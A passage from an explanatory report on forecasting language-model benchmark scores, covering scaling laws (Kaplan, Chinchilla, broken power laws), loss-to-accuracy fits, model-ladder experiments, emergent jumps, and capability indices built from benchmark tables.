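PaLM's position on the chart was also partly a guess, because Google had not published a comparable loss. Finnveden calculated one from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, whereas the GPT-3 models had measured losses. GPT-3's loss was slightly worse than the scaling law predicted, which made the gap between it and PaLM look too large. PaLM used only 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-3 used more than 13 times as much as the next-largest model in its family.

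In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2023) repeated the exercise with two newer models. Google had not disclosed PaLM-2's size, so he relied on a leak to CNBC, which said the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. He estimated its training compute at between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PaLM-2's average score was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below it at the higher one, so the chart couldn't show whether the forecast was slightly too low or slightly too high.

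For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assumed that OpenAI had divided it well between size and text. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in his original data:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4 compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grade-school science | Above |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | On it |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | Below |
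| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | Below |
| *Average* | | On it |

Finnveden had expected better methods and fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the trend, so he judged its result to be perhaps slightly below the trend. He also described the extrapolation as very noisy and the four benchmarks as almost saturated, which limits how far off even a poor forecast can be.

By then he had refitted the curves to include PaLM and replaced the scaling law, so this was also not a test of the forecast he published in 2020.

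### How a new scaling law sped up the forecast

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the difference mainly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took losses from partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Hoffmann and colleagues say this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained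 were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

When Finnveden switched to the Chinchilla law in 2023, his forecast for a given amount of compute went up even before he added any new scores. Chinchilla divides compute better between model size and data, so a model needs less compute to reach the same loss, and therefore the same predicted score.

Suppose a developer starts from GPT-3 and increases compute a thousandfold, following the advice of Kaplan and colleagues. Based on the refitted constants, a training run that divided its compute well between model size and data would reach the same loss with about 11 times less compute. One reader of the 2022 post had estimated a 100-fold saving from the published charts, for models trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP.

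Finnveden objected that his own forecast had not followed that advice that far. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves pointed out that two formulas in their 2020 paper contradicted each other. One predicted loss from compute, and the other predicted it from model size and the amount of text. Beyond about 1 trillion parameters, the compute formula predicted losses that, according to the other formula, would need more text than the compute could process.

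Finnveden therefore used the formula that includes both size and text, in which the amount of text grows as the 0.74 power of size. Under that rule, the saving from the Chinchilla law for the same thousandfold increase is only about 2.5 times.

Switching scaling laws raises a second problem, because losses from different papers aren't on the same scale. Loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, and also on which text the test uses. A loss of 2.0 in the GPT-3 paper and a loss of 2.0 in the Chinchilla formula can mean different levels of ability.

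For the GPT-3 models, Finnveden used the older law to calculate the model size and amount of text that would give each measured loss, then put those values into the Chinchilla formula. He could instead have put in the models' actual sizes and 300 billion tokens. The two methods agree at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP but differ in compute by a factor of 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. This difference changes the slope of every fitted curve. A forecaster can avoid the problem by calculating all the losses with one formula or by measuring them all on the same text.

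### Sigmoids or broken curves

The choice of a sigmoid is itself open to dispute. In a comment on the 2023 post, Ethan Caballero, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, argued that sigmoids don't extrapolate accurately and recommended his own formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws into one smooth curve. With a single join, or break, the formula is

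y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y might be the error rate and x the training compute. The constant a is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, b sets the height of the curve, d is the amount of compute at which the curve breaks, and f sets how gradual the break is. Ignoring a, the error falls as x^(−c₀) well before the break and as x^(−(c₀ + c₁)) well after it. If c₀ is 0.05 and c₁ is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 11% well before the break and by 37% well after it.

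A sigmoid is more rigid because, when x is the logarithm of compute, the rate at which scores first rise above chance also determines the rate at which they later approach the maximum. Finnveden took Caballero's claim to be mainly that the first rate is little help in predicting the second. Forecasts can differ a lot depending on which view is used, for example if a model has a rescaled score of 50% and one forecaster continues a sigmoid that gains one logit per tenfold increase in compute, while another assumes that each tenfold increase cuts the error by 37%.

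| Further increase in compute | Sigmoid | Error falls by 37% each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 73% | 68% |
| 100 times | 88% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 95% | 87% |

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four older ones by fitting each to results from smaller models or datasets and forecasting the results of larger ones. Theirs was the most accurate on 75% of language tasks and 69% of image-classification tasks. One of the older formulas, which includes the ordinary sigmoid as a special case, was the most accurate on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks. This is fairly strong evidence against sigmoids where the data are good.

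Finnveden replied that his data were much too noisy for a forecast based on the last few points. A curve with one break has six constants to fit, whereas a sigmoid with fixed ends has only two. He had data from eight GPT-3 models per category, plus one or two later models. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough segments, their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to past scores is no evidence that the forecast will be right.

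Caballero notes that their formula can't predict a sufficiently sharp break from earlier points either, and that predicting even a gradual one takes a very large number of repeated training runs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. A flat stretch can mean that performance has nearly reached its limit or that it hasn't started to improve. The smaller GPT-3 models, which all did badly at arithmetic, are an example of the second case.

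Lee and colleagues deal with this by forecasting a range instead of a single curve. They train a neural network on many artificial scaling curves, some with breaks, to estimate how a partly visible curve may continue. But when the visible part ends with the error falling, they too assume no further break will come, because allowing for one would make the range too wide to be useful.

As a compromise for data like his, Finnveden suggested fitting a power law only to the scores above about 50%. This drops the assumption that early and late progress are linked, and it needs far fewer constants than a broken curve. But it discards most of the data on any benchmark that models have only recently begun to solve, so forecasters have little choice but to use the sigmoid for those benchmarks.

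## How reliable the step from loss to score is

Finnveden checked his curves against later models that differed from GPT-3 in training text and methods as well as in loss, so when a forecast was wrong, he couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Since 2024, several groups have run cleaner tests by training a family of small models, forecasting the scores of larger models trained in the same way, and comparing the forecasts with the actual scores.

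### Forecasting 7B and 13B models from small ones

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the benchmark scores of two larger ones. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they trained each size four times, with 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The two larger models belong to the open OLMo 2 family. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and was trained on 5 trillion. The small models shared their design and mixture of text, and training all 16 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

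They forecast each score in two steps. First, the scaling-law formula, refitted for each task, gives a task loss from model size and dataset size. Task loss is the model's error on the text of the correct answers only. A sigmoid then converts the task loss into accuracy. They fitted the sigmoid on about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the ladder models saved during training.

All eight tasks are multiple choice. The testers put each option after the question in turn and count the one with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The table gives the forecast errors in percentage points. In the last two columns, the forecasts use a general loss, measured on web text from C4, instead of the task loss.

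| Task | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
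| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| *Average* | | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Forecasts based on task loss were good on the first four tasks and poor on both ARC sets. The 7B model scored about 62% on ARC-Challenge, but the forecast was about 51%. Both steps contributed to this error. The forecast task loss was 7% too high, and the sigmoid gave an accuracy nearly 8% too low even with the model's actual task loss. On Social IQa, the two steps had errors of 4.3% and 4.7%, but these partly cancelled, so the final forecast was 2% off.

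The general loss did far better on ARC and had a lower average error. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, whose measured scores are less noisy because they have many questions. That is a sensible reason, but a forecaster would not have known in advance that ARC needed the general loss.

They also looked for a warning sign that a task will be hard to forecast. Across ten tasks, including two that they had left out of the main test as too noisy, they measured how much the loss of the largest ladder model varied over its last ten checkpoints. This variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the sigmoid step for the 7B model, but the correlation falls to 0.33 without WinoGrande, one of the two noisy tasks. The correlation with the error of the full two-step forecast is only 0.32, even with WinoGrande included. Low variation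 is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate, though high variation is still a reason for caution.

The experiment supports the assumption, which Finnveden called crucial, that models with the same loss get about the same score whatever their size. On each task, checkpoints from all four ladder sizes fell close to a single curve, with average fitting errors of 0.4% to 2.6%. However, these models were all trained on the same text.

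### Averages and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web-based text. They fitted the step from loss to score with

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where L is the general loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. The targets here were models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. The fit used six models, which together took about a twentieth of the compute of one target. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the model's actual error rate.

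| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. If a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, an 80% relative error is 24 percentage points, which makes the forecast useless. But the forecasts for the 17-task average were excellent, presumably because errors on single tasks went in both directions and cancelled out. This favours forecasting averaged benchmarks like SuperGLUE, although errors would cancel less across its eight tasks than across 17.

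The figure of 0.05% was partly luck. Leaving out the largest of the six models, which has 1.4 billion parameters and accounts for almost nine tenths of the compute used for the fit, raised the error to 10.64%. For a different target, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the error was 3.6%. By contrast, Gadre and colleagues forecast the loss of both kinds of target to within 0.7% from models trained with much less compute.

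HellaSwag was one of the easiest tasks for Bhagia's group to predict, but Gadre's group predicted it worst, probably because of differences in the fit. Gadre's group used six models, five of them with less than half a billion parameters, and a loss unrelated to the task. Bhagia's group used 16 models, hundreds of checkpoints and a task-specific loss. A ladder can also use too little compute to predict a task that a larger ladder predicts well. When Bhagia's group cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the MMLU error rose from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

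### How often scores follow a regular trend

Gadre's group chose the 17 tasks from 46, keeping a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat random guessing by 10 points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plotted scores against loss for all 46. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

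For this figure, Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable only if its scores form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They class S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, though a forecaster who fits sigmoids would hope to predict some of them. Many of the 46 tasks were also too hard for models this small, so the share of predictable tasks could be higher among larger models. But tasks that small models can do aren't always predictable either. CommonsenseQA passed the original filter, and its scores still went up and down.

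The same task can also give different results in different experiments. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in another group's models, but that group and Gadre's used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in that group's models, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend appeared over the wider range in Gadre's data.

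The most troubling result for anyone who combines models from several developers is that the relationship between loss and score can change with the text used to measure the loss. Lourie's group compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models got better HellaSwag scores than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational reading task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training text seemed better. So Finnveden's assumption can fail when models have learned from different text, and putting all the losses on one scale doesn't fix it.

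One remedy is to use many losses instead of one. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts scores on 14 benchmarks from the losses on many separate texts and reports low errors on all of them. An accurate fit takes more than 200 texts, which is practical for a developer but not for an outsider who can't run the model.

### Why the wrong options matter

On a multiple-choice test, a model's loss can fall without its accuracy rising. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer, but accuracy depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace much of the unpredictability of benchmark scores to this difference.

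Suppose four models of increasing size answer the same four-option question. The probabilities below are the ones each model gives to each option as a continuation of the question. A model's probabilities don't add up to 100% because it also gives some probability to other text.

| Model | Right answer | Best wrong option | Other two options | Loss on right answer | Right answer's share of the four | Marked |
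|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 40% | Correct |
| Medium | 6% | 9% | 3% | 2.8 | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 20% | 25% | 5% | 1.6 | 40% | Wrong |
| Largest | 45% | 30% | 5% | 0.8 | 56% | Correct |

The loss improves at every step, but the answer goes from correct to wrong and back to correct. A larger model has learned what a plausible answer looks like, so it assigns more probability to a tempting wrong option as well as to the right one. The small and large models both give the right answer 40% of the total probability across the four options, but only the small model is scored correct, because it spreads the remaining 60% more evenly.

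To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues checked how closely each quantity tracked training compute on individual questions, using five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share of the probability on the listed options reached that level on only about 40%, and accuracy on fewer still. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change whether the model gets the question right, and those changes need not cancel out.

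To address this, Bhagia et al. tried forecasting a loss that includes the wrong options. The second step, the sigmoid from loss to score, became more accurate, but the first step, forecasting the loss, became harder. The full forecast got worse, with average errors of 5.1 points for the 7B model and 5.3 for the 13B. The new loss varied so little that tiny errors in it noticeably changed the predicted score. On PIQA, a model with a loss of 0.69 is guessing at random, and one with a loss of 0.65 scores 83%.

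### Skipping the loss altogether

If each step adds error, a forecaster might do better with one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, fit accuracy directly to training compute:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. Suppose Q is 30% now and α is 0.2. Then −ln(Q) is 1.20, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.63, so the score rises to 47%, then 62%, then 74%. A sigmoid that passes through 30% and 47% gives 64% and 79% for the next two scores, so the choice between these curves matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

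They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of text. For the main test, they kept to 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and were under 2 points on eight of the benchmarks. Caballero's broken curve had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, so this test doesn't show which shape is right.

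In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points. The error of forecasts made through loss averaged 4.4 points when the second step used a straight line and 4.7 when it used a sigmoid. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding errors. They also say that the two-step fits often match the training data better but still extrapolate worse. In their results, however, the direct formula also matched the training data better on average.

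Bhagia's group had an average error of over 30 points when they predicted accuracy from model size and training tokens in one step, which seems to contradict this result. But their one-step formula had seven constants, fitted to only 16 finished models, and it failed completely on CommonsenseQA. The Apple formula has two constants. The failure is therefore evidence against fitting too many constants to too few models, rather than against predicting the score directly.

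The 7B and 13B targets also took far more compute than the largest ladder model, about 80 and 200 times as much, compared with at most 6.7 times in the Apple study. Bhagia's two-step forecasts were off by about 4 points over this longer range, slightly less than Apple's two-step forecasts over the shorter one. The benchmarks were different, but this suggests that a careful two-step forecast can be more accurate than the version Apple tested. None of these studies compared the best versions of both methods over the same long range.

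The Apple study also comes closest to the 2020 proposal, because one version of the formula takes both size and data:

−ln(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula's average error was 1.8 points on runs that weren't used to fit it, which had either more compute or 160 tokens per parameter. This is much lower than the SuperGLUE regression's error because one team trained every model with the same method and the same mixture of text. When the team trained on C4 instead, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and maths fell to chance.

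Apple's group also excluded from its fits any run that scored within 5 points of chance, where models could barely do the task, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by benchmark. Lourie's group included tasks that small models can barely do, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Work from 2026 has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) agrees with the critics that no single type of curve fits all tasks, and that averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information. It instead uses a neural network to predict later accuracies from the accuracies and token-by-token losses of earlier checkpoints. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for sigmoid-type laws. This helps a developer partway through a training run, but outsiders can't use the method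 because they have no checkpoints to feed in. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested these laws on hard reasoning tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Those tasks are closer than school science questions to the benchmarks people now want to forecast.

### Sudden jumps

Some scores stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise sharply. This can happen even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row, each with the same chance of success. The chance of solving it is the chance per step raised to the tenth power.

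| Success per step | Loss per step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

If a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds about 3 points to its score, and raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 25. Real tasks don't fit this calculation exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model may notice a mistake and correct it.

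Taking logarithms removes the jump. In this example, −ln(score) is ten times the loss per step, so if the loss per step falls as a power of compute, −ln(score) does too, which is the Apple formula. This is only one possible reason the formula works, and Krajewski's group don't claim to know why it does, but it is a reason to plot the logarithm of the score when a task has many steps. OpenAI did something similar before releasing GPT-4. According to Krajewski's group, it extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a programming test, from models with about 1,000 times less compute.

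Other jumps remain after a change of scale. Bhagia's group also tested their targets in the more usual multiple-choice format, in which the prompt lists all the options and the model replies with a letter. Early in training, the 7B and 13B models both answered at random. Each model's accuracy then rose quickly at the same point on every task, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. Presumably the models had learned to match answers to letters, which has little to do with knowing the answers.

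Both jumps came at about 1.2 to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, calculated from the model sizes and the text per step. That is more than six times the compute of the largest ladder model. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, but the ladder was clearly too small to show the jump. To forecast MMLU in this format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from up to halfway through the 7B model's training. The forecasts were then within half a point, but they required far more than 1% of the compute.

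### Why scores near zero say so little

Suppose a benchmark has 200 of the ten-step tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time has about an 82% chance of solving none of them, and a model that gets each step right 20% of the time will almost certainly solve none. Both will probably score zero, even though the first is much closer to a higher score. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per step, the first model needs about 500 times its current compute to solve 35% of the tasks, and the second needs nearly 9,000 times its own.

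A score based on only a few correct answers is still unreliable. On the same 200 tasks, the gap between one and three correct answers is 1.1 logits, the same as the gap between 50% and 75%, so two lucky answers can change the slope of a fitted sigmoid a lot. A logit fit also can't include a score of zero, because its logit is minus infinity, and leaving out the zeros keeps only the luckier small models.

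On a multiple-choice test, scores near the guessing rate have the same problem. If guessing gives 25% and the test has 500 questions, chance moves a score by about 2 points either way, which can be more than the gain the forecaster is trying to extrapolate.

A better approach is to make the task easier until small models can do part of it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength. With strong enough hints, models that score near zero on the original benchmark get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger. A single formula in compute and hint level, fitted to the smallest models, forecasts the scores of larger models without hints. A curve fitted only to the same small models' unhinted scores gave forecasts that were too high. The method requires writing suitable hints and rerunning the models, so published scores alone aren't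 enough.

### Adding design choices to size and data

The ladder experiments all hold design and training methods fixed, but a forecast of the top score on a public benchmark can't assume they will stay fixed, because the next record may come from a different developer using different methods. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter, using 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It trained a statistical model to predict their results on 12 benchmarks, once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens alone and once with design choices added.

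The added information covered the models' architecture and the mix of web pages, code, books and academic text in the training data. Because many developers don't publish that mix, Liu and colleagues also had each model write thousands of texts with no prompt and sorted the texts by type. For models whose training mix was known, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.92 with the share in the training data.

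Including design choices as inputs improved the predictions on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. If this is a reduction in error, a typical miss of 5 points would shrink to between 3.6 and 4.9. So most of this method's predictive power comes from model size and the number of training tokens, and the recorded design choices add a modest amount. Models with 15% to 25% code in their training text struck the best balance between language and programming tasks. But developers who choose a good share of code may also do other things well, and a comparison of existing models can't separate the effects of those other things from the effect of the code.

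The improvement is also hard to use in a forecast, because someone predicting a score two years ahead would first have to predict the design choices, which have no trend as steady as compute's. The study left out mixture-of-experts models and any model with post-training, which together include most of the systems that now set records.

Models with similar compute get widely varying scores, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the score attainable after post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than the typical score. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimates are 42% on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. An attainable score is a better target than an average one for forecasting records, because a record comes from whichever developer used its compute best.

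## Using a general capability score as the middle step

Loss is hard to use as the middle step when the models come from different developers, because their losses aren't on the same scale and most leading developers don't disclose them. Pre-training loss also doesn't reflect improvements from post-training. Benchmark results are easier to get, because anyone with access to a model can test it. A forecaster can combine results from many benchmarks into a capability score and use it to predict the score on the target benchmark.

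### Building a score from a table of results

The usual method is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation.

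Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied the method to 77 open models. Five of their models and three of their benchmarks are enough to show how it works. After subtracting each benchmark's average, the best weights give

PC-1 = 0.71 × (MMLU − 55) + 0.37 × (ARC-Challenge − 57.6) + 0.59 × (HumanEval − 29.2)

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval | PC-1 | Training compute, FLOP | Compute Llama 2 would need for the same PC-1 |
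|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 26 | 41 | 9 | −39 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 53 | 13 | −19 | 8.4 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Phi-2 | 58 | 61 | 49 | 15 | 2.3 × 10²² | 8.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 | 67 | 30 | 15 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 77 | 66 | 45 | 28 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The squared differences from the averages add up to 3,460 across the three benchmarks, and the squared PC-1 scores add up to 3,119, so PC-1 accounts for 90% of the variance. ARC-Challenge gets the smallest weight mainly because its scores cover the narrowest range.

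Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B have the same general capability score (a PC-1 of 15) but quite different strengths. A PC-1 of 15 implies a score of about 38% on HumanEval, a programming test. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 49%, and Llama-2-70B scored 30%.

The last column uses the two Llama 2 models to convert PC-1 into compute. Llama-2-70B took ten times as much compute as Llama-2-7B and its PC-1 is 34 points higher, so the column treats 34 points as a tenfold increase in compute. Ruan and colleagues use a similar conversion to put all their models on one compute scale. By this measure, Phi-2 did as well as a Llama 2 model with 38 times its compute. But Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text generated by other models, and Phi-2's figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text. Pythia-6.9B also looks more efficient than Llama 2, probably because its MMLU score is close to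 the 25% expected from guessing and can't fall much further.

### What Ruan and colleagues found

The full study covered 21 model families and eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. PC-1, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together accounted for about 97%. The second component mostly reflected maths and code, and the third mostly code.

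Within each family, PC-1 rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

PC-1 = θ × log(C) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in PC-1 within a family. This is weaker evidence for a family like Llama 2, which has only three sizes, but the pattern also held in families with more sizes.

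To predict a new benchmark, Ruan and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first three components:

score = σ(β₁ × PC-1 + β₂ × PC-2 + β₃ × PC-3 + α)

The main test used the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B to predict the scores of the other 30. The targets included word unscrambling and questions in Persian, two tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps. With results from so many models, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. Predictions from the components had much lower errors than predictions from training compute, presumably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of capability in different model families.

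They also predicted how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They held out the best tenth of the models for this test. The predictions were accurate, but that group contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions still held up well, which is stronger evidence than accuracy on models that already existed when the formulas were published. Forecasters may not need many models to fit such a curve, since 12 well-chosen ones gave about the same accuracy as all 47.

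Each prediction in these tests needs the new model's results on the standard benchmarks, so none of the tests is a forecast in the full sense. Ruan and colleagues clarified this after the first version of their paper. Someone forecasting two years ahead has no such results and must first forecast the capability score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores. Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of theirs, but a table that mixes old and new benchmarks has far more gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits its statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of its table is empty.

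A formula in which a benchmark score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty can link models through the tests they share. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one, while model B scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 12% on a hard one. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1 for every benchmark, A's capability is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the medium benchmark's. B's capability is one unit above the medium benchmark's difficulty and two units below the hard benchmark's. So B is two units more capable than A, and the hard benchmark is six units harder than the easy one, even though neither model was tested on both.

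The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. A recent version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SuperGLUE. Stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the fit, so the units are arbitrary and are set by fixing the scores of two models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) gives those scores as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0%. If a known share of a benchmark's questions are faulty, Epoch AI also counts the highest achievable score as 100%. For example, 43% of the questions in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, had errors, so a raw score of 30% becomes 30/57, or 53%. Epoch AI takes each model's best result on each benchmark and drops models with fewer than four results.

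This correction can change a forecast a lot. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists index values of 138.8 for one version of GPT-5 nano and 142.0 for one version of GPT-5 mini, with FrontierMath scores of 8% and 19%. For a model with an index value of 150, a sigmoid through these two points forecasts a score of about 75% with a ceiling of 100%, and about 51% with a ceiling of 57%. The best published score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so the lower ceiling removes most of the error, though two points are far too few for a good forecast.

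Forecasting with the index also requires a trend in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) and places GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 3.0 and slope 3, GPT-5 should score σ(3 × (2.65 − 3.0)), or 26%. A year later, the best model would be at 3.20 and should score 65%, or between 57% and 72% given the uncertainty in the trend.

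The trend has already changed at least once. A line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated capability over the following year, because reasoning models arrived. Ho and colleagues chose that date because it was about the worst possible starting point for a forecast, so a typical forecast might do better.

The estimate of a benchmark's difficulty can also be wrong. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the sigmoid. Ho and colleagues think the fit tends to overestimate difficulty in this case, which would make forecasts for new benchmarks too low.

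### What a single number leaves out

The formula fits most benchmarks fairly well. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real Python projects, was an exception. The predicted scores were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

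Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at code and poor at maths and images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index with four dimensions: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests.

Extra capability dimensions describe the models better but give the forecaster more trends to predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark depends heavily on a specialized skill, extrapolating from the benchmark's past scores may work better than using a general capability score.

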